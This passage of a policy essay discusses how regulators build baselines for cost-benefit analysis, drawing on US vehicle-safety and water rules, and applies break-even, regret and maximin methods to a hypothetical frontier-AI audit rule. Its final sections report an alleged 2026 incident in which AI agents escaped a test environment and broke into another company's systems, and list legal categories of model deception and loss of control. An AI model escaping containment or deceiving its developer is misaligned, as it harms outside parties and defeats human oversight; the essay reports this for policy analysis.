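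Ellig and Broughel also argue that an agency can't identify the best option without a baseline. Their example of good practice is a 2011 Department of Transportation proposal to require commercial vehicles to have electronic recorders that log drivers' hours. The department was also considering new limits on those hours, so it compared three versions of the recorder rule with three baselines. It forecast how many firms would install recorders voluntarily and did not count those recorders as an effect of the rule.

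| Yearly net benefit, $m | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who keep paper logs | 715 | 799 | 859 |
| The same, plus nearly all passenger-carrying vehicles | 654 | 738 | 798 |
| All drivers subject to limits on hours | 334 | 418 | 478 |

The narrowest version comes first under every baseline, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the choice of baseline could not have changed the order. Moving from the first baseline to the second adds $84m to every version, and moving to the third adds $144m. Subtracting the same baseline from several options doesn't change their order, but analysts need the baseline to find out whether the best option is better than no rule at all.

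Uncertainty about developers' intentions can still affect how two rules compare if one leaves some developers free to choose. In the audit example, a rule that covered only the developers without audits would tie with the universal rule if the other developers kept their audits, and fall $1.4bn behind if they stopped.

### Reversing cameras

Car safety offers some of the best evidence that a regulator can build a usable baseline while an industry is changing. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new vehicles to show the driver the area directly behind, which in practice means a camera and a screen. Congress had ordered the rule in 2007. Reversing light vehicles were killing about 210 people a year, nearly a third of them under five.

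To estimate how many deaths cameras would prevent, NHTSA first calculated how effective they would be. It estimated that, with the wider of two camera types, a driver could in principle avoid 90 per cent of these crashes and the camera would show the obstacle in 100 per cent of them. In experiments, 37 per cent of drivers then avoided the obstacle. Multiplying the three figures gives an effectiveness of 33 per cent, and the same calculation gives 28 per cent for the narrower type. On these estimates, cameras on every vehicle would save 58 to 69 lives a year.

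Carmakers were already fitting cameras voluntarily. NHTSA used sales projections for the models that would offer them in model year 2014 to estimate that 57 per cent of new vehicles would have one. It then extended the past sales trend and reached 73 per cent for 2018, the first year of full compliance. NHTSA could credit the rule only with cameras on the remaining 27 per cent of vehicles, which it estimated would save 13 to 15 lives a year. (Exactly 27 per cent of the total would be 16 to 19 lives, but NHTSA describes its figure as about a quarter.) The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release gave the total of 58 to 69, noting that it included vehicles that already had cameras.

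The baseline had risen a lot in a short time. When NHTSA proposed the rule in 2010, it assumed that 19.8 per cent of vehicles would have cameras without it, and estimated the cost at $1.9bn to $2.7bn a year. Raising the assumption to 73 per cent would by itself cut that estimate to between $0.6bn and $0.9bn. Cheaper cameras brought the final estimate down to between $546m and $620m. Relying on the 2010 baseline would have overstated the number of affected vehicles about threefold.

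NHTSA also had to judge how much of the voluntary adoption came from carmakers acting early because they expected the rule. It thought most of it had other causes. Navigation screens had made cameras cheaper to add, some carmakers were adding them before a model's normal redesign, and drivers were buying kits to install themselves. Honda had already made cameras standard in 94 per cent of its vehicles by 2013. To allow for doubt, NHTSA calculated a second baseline, which assumed that market demand explained all of the adoption on the 2008 to 2012 trend and half of the adoption above it. This put adoption in 2018 at 59 per cent instead of 73.

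| | 73% would have cameras anyway | 59% would have cameras anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits of the rule | $265m–$396m | $398m–$595m |
| Yearly costs of the rule | $546m–$620m | $827m–$924m |

Even the lower baseline may overstate what the market would have done on its own, since nearly all of the 2008–2012 trend came after Congress had ordered the rule. But the rule's costs exceed its measured benefits in both columns. NHTSA adopted it anyway, because Congress required it and because the agency believed the monetary estimates left out a good deal, including the suffering of parents who had run over their own children.

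A supporter of ordinary methods can fairly cite this case. NHTSA faced a fast-changing market and uncertain motives, showed its assumptions, and got the same answer across the range it tested. The answer stayed the same partly because NHTSA assumed that a camera did equal good on every vehicle and scaled costs and benefits by nearly the same proportion. As the audit example showed, when voluntary adoption works that way, it changes the size of a rule's net benefit but not its sign.

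NHTSA's prices suggest that adoption of cameras was selective. Adding a camera cost $43 to $45 in a vehicle that already had a screen, and adding both a camera and a screen cost $132 to $142. Of the 16 million vehicles NHTSA expected to be sold each year, the rule affected about 4.3 million, and its benefits come to roughly $60 to $90 for each. On those figures, a camera was worth its cost only in a vehicle that already had a screen. The rule's total cost works out at about $126 to $143 per affected vehicle, so nearly all of those vehicles must have lacked screens.

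This is the same pattern as in the audit example, where the firms that act voluntarily are those that can do so cheaply. If some carmakers had fitted cameras to vehicles with screens only because they expected the rule, those vehicles would have added more to the rule's benefits than to its costs. In its second baseline, NHTSA instead priced the extra vehicles like the rest. It did not need to be more exact, because Congress had already required a rule. An agency free to decide whether to have a rule would have had to examine more closely which vehicles were in the baseline.

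Nobody can now check whether the 73 per cent estimate was right, because the final rule required carmakers to fit cameras whatever they would have done otherwise. An agency can learn from earlier rules how well it estimates costs, but it learns much less about the accuracy of its baselines.

### Automatic emergency braking

With cameras, NHTSA could count the vehicles that had one and attribute the rest to the rule. That approach would have produced a badly wrong estimate for automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an imminent crash and brake if the driver does not.

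In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the US market committed to making automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. They largely did so, and about 90 per cent of the light vehicles they made in 2022 had it. An analyst who looked only at these figures would have concluded that a rule could change only the remaining 10 per cent of the market.

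But the carmakers had committed only to systems that work at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h, faster than the commitment covered. Only about 65 per cent of new vehicles met the braking tests in NHTSA's consumer rating programme. The new rule is stricter than both the commitment and those tests, requiring vehicles to avoid collisions at higher speeds and to detect pedestrians, including in the dark, when about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur.

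NHTSA therefore used the systems already on the road as its baseline and estimated the cost of improving them. Better software for every new vehicle would cost $282m a year, and a second radar sensor for the 5 per cent that needed one would cost $72m, for a total of $354m. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year and bring a net benefit of between $5.8bn and $7.3bn over the vehicles' lifetimes. The carmakers' commitment made the rule cheaper because most of the hardware was already in place, but it left most of the safety problem unsolved.

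A baseline for AI audits therefore needs more than a count of the developers that have one. Such a count does not distinguish an auditor who checks only that a developer follows its own framework from one who tests the model. If a new rule mainly improves existing audits, its costs and benefits come from that improvement and are hard to estimate from the share of developers with some kind of audit.

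NHTSA also gave reasons to think that voluntary progress would stall. Adoption of stability control and rear cameras had reached about 70 per cent while they were covered only by its rating programme. It was less sure that ratings would work for pedestrian braking, which protects people outside the car and so gives buyers less reason to pay for it. This concern is stronger for frontier AI, since many of the people at risk from a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. Customer demand may sustain tests of a product's reliability but not tests that protect other people.

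Existing policies can change even in this industry. The rule gives most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told a court that it was preparing a proposal to allow two more years, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The law firm noted that the 2029 date would remain in force unless the department adopted the change. As with the EU's postponed duties, an analyst might reasonably run a second baseline with the later date.

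### Confidential product plans

In both cases NHTSA learned much from the companies. It took the 65 per cent figure from the sales projections carmakers give it each year. In its 2023 braking proposal, it assumed that better software would be enough for every vehicle, until commenters pointed out that some would need new hardware. During the camera rulemaking, the suppliers Sony and Magna said that costs would fall as production grew, and Sony predicted that voluntary adoption would at least double by 2013. Companies have their own reasons for telling a regulator such things, but because their interests differ, the regulator can compare what several of them say.

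For fuel-economy standards in the 2000s, NHTSA went further and asked carmakers for their confidential product plans, which described the models, engines and sales they expected for years ahead. NHTSA used the plans to project the fleet that carmakers would sell without tighter standards. It then estimated which technologies each company would have to add, and at what cost.

Outsiders could not see carmakers' plans, so they could not check the baseline. When NHTSA and EPA jointly issued standards for model years 2012 to 2016 in 2010, they built the baseline from public data on model year 2008 vehicles and added sales forecasts. Critics could then examine the starting fleet and test other assumptions. The baseline lost some accuracy, however, because it left out models introduced after 2008 and included some that carmakers had since dropped.

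The fuel-economy case partly answers the objection that a baseline is impossible because companies' plans are private. A regulator with enough authority can ask for the plans and keep them secret while using them. But a company that knows why the regulator is asking has a motive to distort its plans, for instance by leaving out improvements so that a tighter standard looks more expensive. The public also has to take a confidential baseline on trust, unless the law makes companies disclose the information behind it.

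Carmakers' plans also stay useful for longer than AI developers' plans. In January, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period on a fuel-economy proposal that covers model years up to 2031. Carmakers design vehicles and order parts years ahead, so their plans for several years ahead reflect money committed as well as intentions. An AI developer could say what tests it intends to run on its next model, but a plan for its 2031 models would be close to guesswork.

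### What carries over from cars

NHTSA's camera baseline relied heavily on the argument that once a carmaker has designed a camera into a model, customers' expectations and the risk of lawsuits will stop it from removing the camera. That made it safe to assume that voluntary adoption would continue. An audit, by contrast, is a service that a developer buys again each year or for each model, and it can decline to buy the next one. Contracts, insurers or large customers might oblige it to continue, but an analyst would need evidence of that for each developer.

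Cars are also easy to inspect. A buyer can see whether a vehicle has a camera, and a laboratory can measure how well it brakes. NHTSA's braking test procedure specifies even the temperature of the brakes before each run (between 65 and 100°C) and how the dummy vehicle reflects radar, so two laboratories that follow it should get similar results. AI safety audits have no equally settled procedure, and two auditors may mean different things when they report that a developer's safeguards are adequate.

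The number of decisions behind a forecast also matters. A forecast for cameras averages over many car models and 16 million sales a year, so one carmaker's change of plan moves it only slightly. In frontier AI, a few developers account for most of the activity, and a decision by one of them can move the whole baseline in a way that a smooth trend line describes poorly.

Accident records are the part of NHTSA's analysis that is hardest to replace for frontier AI. NHTSA could start with the nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000, and estimate what share of them better brakes would prevent. An analyst of frontier AI has no comparable count of the catastrophes that the rules are meant to prevent. Even with NHTSA's method for estimating adoption, the analyst would still need a harm figure to multiply the adoption estimate by.

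The analogy holds better for costs than for benefits. Auditors issue invoices, so a regulator would need no new theory to find out what developers spend now and what a stricter audit would add. Nor would it need any to follow NHTSA's practice of collecting evidence about motives and publishing results for more than one baseline.

### How well agencies follow their own methods

Agencies often fall short even where the methods fit, judging by the Mercatus Center's own scores. Its reviewers graded the baselines in 72 federal rules from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was 2.4. Four rules scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. Together these make up about a quarter of the sample. The scores are old and rest on the reviewers' judgment, but the faults Ellig and Broughel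 describe are basic. For example, when the Department of Labor proposed a rule on coal dust in mines in 2010, it assumed that future violations would stay at the previous year's level. It gave no evidence for choosing a single year and did not discuss what would happen if the number changed.

A defender of ordinary methods can reply that agencies' poor use of them is a reason to use them better. Reviewers would have to insist on this, and their record is not encouraging. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of OMB, reviews major rules before agencies publish them. Agencies withdraw about 6 per cent of the rules they send it, and the office formally returns fewer than 1 per cent. Cecot and Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put figures on at least some costs and some benefits in only 37 of them. Agencies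 often write the analysis after deciding what the rule will be.

Courts have not demanded much more. A judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but an agency can usually avoid this by giving a reason for each choice in its analysis. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial regulator's rule on data collection even though the regulator had not quantified the rule's benefits, because "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Most challenges to rules concern procedure or legal authority. As of early 2024, courts were therefore unlikely to strike down a federal rule for frontier AI because of a weak baseline. That helps supporters of such a rule, but it also means that the rule's survival in court would be poor evidence that the analysis was sound.

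In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* that judges no longer need to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This makes a rule under a vaguely worded AI statute easier to challenge, and although the decision concerns law rather than economics, it may make judges less deferential in general. The new administration's executive order of January 2025, which revoked the newer Circular A-4, also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's incremental costs by removing old ones.

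This requirement gives agencies a new reason to care about the baseline. In the audit example, the rule's incremental cost is $2.4bn if voluntary audits would continue and $3bn if they would stop. An agency that had to offset the cost with savings would prefer to assume that the audits would continue, even though the rule then has a negative net benefit, but one that had to show a positive net benefit would prefer to assume that they would stop. An agency facing both tests would have a motive to take the cost from the first baseline and the benefit from the second, which would give a net benefit of $1.6bn that neither baseline supports.

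## The view that no single baseline can carry the decision

EPA tells analysts that one baseline is usually enough, and an agency that uses only one can't combine the cost from one baseline with the benefit from another. On another view, relying on a single baseline is a greater danger than such mixing when the possible futures differ widely. In the audit example, an analyst who picks the likelier of the two baselines ignores the other.

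A projection in between can also mislead. Suppose that two developers commission all the voluntary audits, and that expected harm is $8bn if both continue, $8.5bn if one stops and $10bn if both stop. The developers copy each other, and they are equally likely to both continue or both stop. Expected harm is then $9bn, the average of $8bn and $10bn. A central projection in which one continues and the other stops describes a future that nobody expects. It also puts expected harm at only $8.5bn, which understates what the rule could prevent.

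Mistakes matter more when nobody can reverse the result. NHTSA could correct its 2010 estimate of camera adoption in 2014, but once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it), a regulator cannot undo the release, because copies will stay in circulation. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) raised harms of this kind in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, a comment on the draft of the 2023 Circular A-4 written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They welcomed the draft's advice on baselines, but pointed out that its advice on using several models was mostly in a footnote. They also asked OMB to explain how agencies should identify irreversible outcomes and value the chance to decide later.

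Economists call the value of that chance option value. According to EPA, waiting has a positive value when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. Opponents of a rule can also use this argument if the rule would require investments that firms could never recover. But a government can stop requiring a yearly audit at any time, so in the audit example waiting is more likely to cause the irreversible loss.

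The demand for firm evidence may favour inaction. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that AI companies control much of the evidence and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After users found in 2023 that Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Past experience can also give false reassurance. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart after launch in 1986, and a baseline projected from those flights would have included no accident.

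Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. But they think thin evidence is a reason to adopt documentation and reporting rules now, because those rules produce evidence. They include independent risk assessments among the 15 measures they recommend, so their argument would apply to the rule in the audit example.

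Their answer to worries about cost is weaker. They say that compliance may be trivial for developers already planning similar steps, and that leading developers have publicly committed to even the most burdensome steps. If those developers would keep their commitments anyway, the rule changes little of what they do, and the developers whose conduct it does change may face the highest costs, as in the audit example.

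### Several baselines and the 2019 water rule

EPA allows more than one baseline when analysts can't find a single reasonable description of the world without the rule. Its guidelines give the example of a 2015 rule that defined which streams, ponds and wetlands counted as "waters of the United States" under the federal Clean Water Act. In 2019 the government repealed that rule and returned to an earlier, narrower definition. Nobody knew how many states would protect the waters that lost federal protection. Where a state did so, repeal would save firms nothing and do no environmental damage.

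For their *Economic Analysis for the Final Rule* (2019), EPA and the Department of the Army sorted the states by their existing laws. For dredging and filling wetlands, they expected 23 states to continue their own wider protections and 18 to do nothing new, and thought nine might step in. For discharges into surface water, they expected 39 states to keep regulating and 11 to cut back. They built three scenarios from these groups. The last column below shows the saved costs minus the lost benefits for each scenario.

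| $m a year | Costs saved | Benefits lost | Net benefit of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest states step in | 115.7–174.4 | 69.1–79.3 | 36.4–105.3 |
| More states step in | 70.8–122.9 | 40.9–42.3 | 28.5–82.0 |
| Most states step in | 60.5–104.3 | 37.2–38.6 | 21.9–67.1 |

The analysts used one baseline, the 2015 rule, and varied their assumptions about what states would do after the repeal. With a new AI rule, the unknown conduct is in the baseline instead, but the method is the same.

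The agencies took no position on which scenario was most likely, but the net benefit is positive in all three, so the choice does not affect its sign. However, the figures include some savings with no matching estimate of lost benefits. For example, they count at least $14m a year that land developers would save by no longer having to offset damage to streams, but nothing for the streams themselves, because the agencies had too few studies to value them. Without such savings, the low end of the net benefit falls to about $5m a year in the first and third scenarios, so a little uncounted damage could reverse the result. The scenarios also all used the same legal baseline, which assumed that the 2015 rule applied everywhere, although courts had blocked it in more than half the states.

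One objection to using several baselines is that people will mix them up. The agencies' summary gave overall ranges of $60.5m to $174.4m for costs saved and $37.2m to $79.3m for benefits lost. A reader who subtracts the largest loss from the smallest saving gets a net loss of $18.8m, which no scenario produces, because the largest loss occurs when few states step in and the smallest saving occurs when many do. EPA warns against this mistake, and analysts can prevent it by calculating net benefit for each baseline before reporting a range.

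Stopping an analyst from picking convenient baselines is harder. In its analysis of the proposed repeal, EPA (2017) named the states' response as a key uncertainty but built no scenarios for it. Wittenberg (2019) reported in *Economic analysis could undermine Trump rule repeal* that EPA had then estimated the costs saved at $162m to $476m a year and the benefits lost at $34m to $73m, quite different from the final figures. Betsy Southerland, a former EPA water official, told Wittenberg that the new assumptions about states were too optimistic. Only 25 states had set stricter discharge standards than the federal government, yet the analysts expected 39 to keep regulating. A lawyer for environmental groups suing over the repeal said the agencies had chosen the result first. The agencies said the repeal rested on the limits of their legal authority and the economic analysis was only for information.

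A further scenario, in which no state stepped in, appeared in an appendix and was excluded from the headline range. This supports the suspicion that agencies can shape a range by leaving scenarios out. But an analyst who uses one baseline can do the same, and readers see less of the choice. Southerland could dispute the figure of 39 because the agencies had published it. The better safeguard is to publish the set of baselines for comment before anyone calculates the results. The public did not see the state scenarios for the 2019 repeal until it was final.

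EPA also wants analysts to use few baselines, because the number of results multiplies with each uncertain factor. Three factors with two possible values each produce eight estimates of net benefit, and the deciding official may choose whichever one they prefer.

### Giving each baseline a probability

A separate executive order required the agencies to report a single figure for savings. They had declined to say which scenario was likely, and they took the midpoint of the overall range, averaging the highest figure from one scenario with the lowest from another. This gave $117.45m, which they then adjusted for inflation and timing. An analyst who will need a single figure can instead choose the weights openly by giving each baseline a probability.

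In the audit example, let *p* be the persistence probability, the chance that voluntary audits continue if the government does not adopt the rule. The rule then has a net benefit of −$0.4bn a year with probability *p*, and of $1bn with probability 1 − *p*. Its expected net benefit, in $bn a year, is:

−0.4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 1.4*p*

The rule's expected net benefit is $0.3bn a year if *p* is 0.5 and -$0.26bn if *p* is 0.9. An analyst who is unsure about *p* can use its average, because expected net benefit is linear in *p*. If every value between 0.5 and 0.9 is equally likely, the average is 0.7 and the expected net benefit is only $0.02bn a year.

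Analysts can extend the method to many uncertain factors with Monte Carlo analysis. They give each factor a range of values with probabilities, then have a computer draw a value for every factor thousands of times and calculate the net benefit for each draw. Besides the average net benefit, the results show how often the rule's costs would exceed its benefits. EPA recommends Monte Carlo analysis where data support the probabilities. Where they don't, it considers a simpler test of a few values more transparent and easier to defend. Analysts can also fill a gap in the data by interviewing experts under a formal procedure and combining their answers.

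Some scholars doubt that such probabilities mean anything for a new technology. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, discusses Knightian uncertainty in his essay *‘We simply do not know’*. Under this kind of uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks it is rare in regulation but real, and he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for stating the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

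Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, replies that the idea is incoherent for policymakers, because they have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and every choice amounts to a bet. On this argument, a government that rejects the audit rule because its expected cost exceeds its expected benefit is betting that *p* is high, even if it has never stated a number. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal probabilities of a sort, and says the same is true of his two dogs' decisions about traffic and strangers. He concludes that such probabilities may be worthless as a guide to action.

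Phillips-Robins is right that nobody can avoid the bet, but making it requires only a view on whether *p* is above or below a certain level, not a precise figure.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds that level. In the audit example, 1 − 1.4*p* equals zero when *p* is about 0.71. The rule has a net benefit if *p* is lower and a net cost if it is higher. Anyone who opposes the rule because of its cost must therefore believe there is at least a 71 per cent chance that developers would keep up their audits without it.

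Sunstein recommends the method for what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know a range but not the probabilities within it. He imagines a rule that costs $100m and has benefits of between $150m and $5bn. The government should adopt it, since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the same way, if the evidence showed only that *p* lay between 0.3 and 0.6, the audit rule's benefits would exceed its cost, and if *p* lay between 0.8 and 0.95 they would not. If the range were 0.5 to 0.9, the method could not show whether the benefits exceeded the cost.

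Somebody still has to judge whether *p* is above or below 0.71, but this is easier than estimating *p*, and people who disagree about the exact value may agree about the side. A wrong judgement also does less harm when *p* is close to 0.71. If *p* is really 0.75 and the government adopts the rule, the expected loss is $0.05bn a year. If *p* is really 0.1 and the government rejects the rule, it gives up $0.86bn. To check whether a break-even value is plausible, EPA suggests comparing it with known cases. For *p*, these would include developers' record of keeping earlier promises.

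The figure of 0.71 also depends on the assumption that audits of every developer would prevent $4bn of harm a year. EPA notes that when two quantities are missing, the analyst gets a line of break-even combinations instead of a single value. Suppose that the costs stay the same, that each half of the industry still accounts for half the benefit, and that the total harm prevented is *H*, in $bn a year. The break-even value of *p* is then:

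(*H* − 3) ÷ (*H*/2 − 0.6)

If audits prevent $3.5bn in harm, the break-even value falls to 0.43, and if they prevent $4.5bn it rises to 0.91. The rule loses money below $3bn even if every developer would otherwise stop auditing. Above $4.8bn, it is worthwhile even if all the present audits would continue, because auditing the remaining developers then justifies the cost by itself. How many voluntary audits would continue therefore affects the decision only if the harm prevented is between $3bn and $4.8bn, a narrow range compared with how far estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ.

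### Regret and worst cases

Some decision rules need no probabilities. One of them, minimax regret, compares how bad each possible mistake would be. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same future.

| Regret, $bn a year | Audits would continue | Audits would stop | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Do not adopt it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

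Minimax regret picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, so here it always favours the rule. Expected value also favours the rule as long as *p* is below 0.71. At 0.9 the two methods conflict, because the $0.4bn mistake is nine times likelier than the $1bn one and only expected value takes that into account. With two choices and two futures, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with an even chance of each future. Sunstein calls the assumption of even chances arbitrary when nothing supports it, and someone with good evidence that *p* is 0.9 has no reason to make it.

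The maximin rule is more cautious and picks the choice with the least bad worst case. Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this rule. He points out that a great many AI experts warn of catastrophe, and says regulators need not wait for exact figures, just as they have not waited for them before acting on climate change or pandemics.

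To apply maximin to the audit example, the analyst adds up harm and audit costs in each future. With the rule, the total is $9bn a year whatever developers would have done. Without it, the total is $8.6bn if they continue and $10bn if they stop. The worst case is $9bn with the rule and $10bn without it, so maximin favours the rule. The government accepts being $0.4bn worse off if developers would have continued, in order to avoid being $1bn worse off if they would have stopped. Applying maximin to net benefits measured from the baseline would give the opposite result, because the rule's worst net benefit is −$0.4bn and the net benefit of doing nothing is always zero. Subtracting the baseline hides how much the total without the rule varies between futures, which is the risk a cautious government wants to insure against.

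Phillips-Robins raises a more serious criticism, that hardly any policy removes the worst case. Audits make a catastrophe less likely, but one could still happen with every developer audited. The totals of $9bn and $10bn include expected harm, which is already weighted by probability. If the analyst instead compares the worst events themselves, they are equally bad with and without the rule, so maximin can't choose between the two. Tokson's argument requires only that regulation reduce a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But judging whether a risk is meaningful, or how far a rule reduces it, requires at least rough probabilities. He also allows that a rule might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the lost benefits of innovation outweigh the harms.

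Sunstein has long been wary of precaution as a general principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he objects that there are risks on every side, including from regulation itself, so a government that tried to guard against all of them could do nothing. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general and defends it only under special conditions. In a later essay on Knightian uncertainty, he considers how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a government gives up by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is far worse and avoiding it means giving up only a modest amount. A yearly audit is therefore a better candidate than a ban on advanced AI, which would give up large gains in health and income.

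Extreme losses also cause problems for expected-value calculations. Phillips-Robins cites the judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that cost, a yearly chance of 1 in 60,000 would account for the entire $10bn of expected harm in the audit example. If the true chance were 1 in 30,000 and audits reduced it by the same proportion, they would prevent $8bn of harm a year, and the rule's benefits would exceed its costs whatever the value of *p*. Hardly anyone could use evidence to tell which of those two chances was right. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to begin with a cost-benefit calculation but to support it with a plausible argument in words when the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

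EPA's guidelines limit how much caution analysts can build into their figures. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to reflect the values of the people a rule affects, so analysts should not add a separate preference for avoiding risk. A government may still decide to be cautious, but it should do so openly after seeing the results.

### Testing rules against many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision-making for problems in which people can't agree on the probabilities. The analyst calculates how each of several candidate policies would perform in a wide range of possible futures, often thousands of them. The analyst then finds the conditions under which each policy fails, looks for changes that would prevent those failures, and runs the test again. The aim is to find a policy that does acceptably well in most futures,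 even if another would do better in the most likely one.

A simplified version of the audit example illustrates the steps by comparing the universal rule with a narrower one that binds only developers who already commission audits. The table gives each rule's net benefit compared with no rule, for three levels of harm that universal audits might prevent.

| Harm prevented by universal audits | Voluntary audits would | Universal rule, $bn a year | Narrower rule, $bn a year |
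|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | continue | −1.4 | 0 |
| $2bn | stop | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| $4bn | continue | −0.4 | 0 |
| $4bn | stop | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| $8bn | continue | +1.6 | 0 |
| $8bn | stop | +5.0 | +3.4 |

The universal rule loses money in three of the six futures, but these may not be equally likely, so its chance of losing money isn't necessarily 50 per cent. The narrower rule doesn't lose money in any of the six, but it gains $1.6bn a year less than the universal rule when universal audits would prevent $8bn of harm.

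A government could fix that weakness by starting with the narrower rule and extending it to all developers if early audits suggested that the harm prevented would exceed $4.8bn a year. The universal rule is better than the narrower one only above that level, whatever developers would have done voluntarily, so the choice between them doesn't depend on *p*. It still depends on an estimate of harm, and a catastrophe could occur at an unaudited developer before the government extended the rule.

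The analyst's choice of futures and candidate rules affects the answer, as the choice of baselines does. The narrower rule might also do worse in practice than in the table. If it covered only developers with audits, they could avoid it by dropping their audits before it became law. Legislators could prevent this by setting a size threshold, as H.R. 9925 does, provided that the developers for whom audits are cheap are also the largest.

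## The view that developers' plans must be disclosed first

Some people hold that governments should make developers disclose their plans and safety practices before imposing costlier rules. On this view, the baseline is uncertain mainly because these facts are private. Break-even analysis and tests against many futures help a government decide without knowing what developers would do, but the developers know at least part of the answer. A company knows whether it has booked next year's audit, how many people it employs to test models, and which tests it skipped before its last release.

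Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out much of the reasoning behind this view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They say that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, and that the industry has not settled on what to publish. They recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and an incident reporting system. Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, and signed SB 53 about three months after the report appeared.

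The case for disclosure draws on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they told the public the science was uncertain. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent while the company called such projections speculative. An economist who built a baseline from either industry's public statements would have projected too little harm and undervalued any rule to reduce it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators need independent ways to check what AI companies tell them, though they do not claim that these companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

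Supporters of disclosure can point to a recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it in November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says it was one of 80 known incidents, and that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta is right, an analyst who relied on those assurances in June would have underestimated the baseline harm.

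None of this proves that disclosure must come first. The California report takes no position on any particular bill and treats better evidence as a complement to other policies. The argument for putting disclosure first also depends on cost. Publishing a test result is usually much cheaper than running a new kind of test, and analysts can reuse the facts in baselines for later rules on audits, cybersecurity or emergency plans. Casper and colleagues argue similarly, accepting delay for limits on AI systems but not for documentation duties.

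### What SB 53 would tell an analyst

A disclosure may describe a developer's present practice, its stated intention or a binding plan, which the developer cannot drop without adverse consequences. The difference matters in the audit example because the analyst already knows which developers commission audits but not whether they would continue. More proof that the audits take place would not help the analyst choose which column of the table to use.

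Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage. The framework is mostly a statement of intention, though a developer can be penalized for not following it. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standard and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. A developer that promises only to consider outside testing could therefore stop such testing without breaking its framework.

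If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework therefore binds the developer only until the developer changes it. An analyst might not learn for up to a month that a developer had dropped its audits.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. These reports describe present practice, one model at a time. If a developer used outside evaluators for five models in a row, that is some evidence that it will use them for the sixth. But the reports do not include its reasons, so an analyst would still not know whether an insurer required the evaluations or the developer wanted to discourage a new law.

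Incident reports could help supply the estimate of harm that the official analyses of AI rules lacked. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

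These definitions leave out a lot. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Until the law changes, an analyst who counted only reportable incidents would miss events that might be early signs of something worse.

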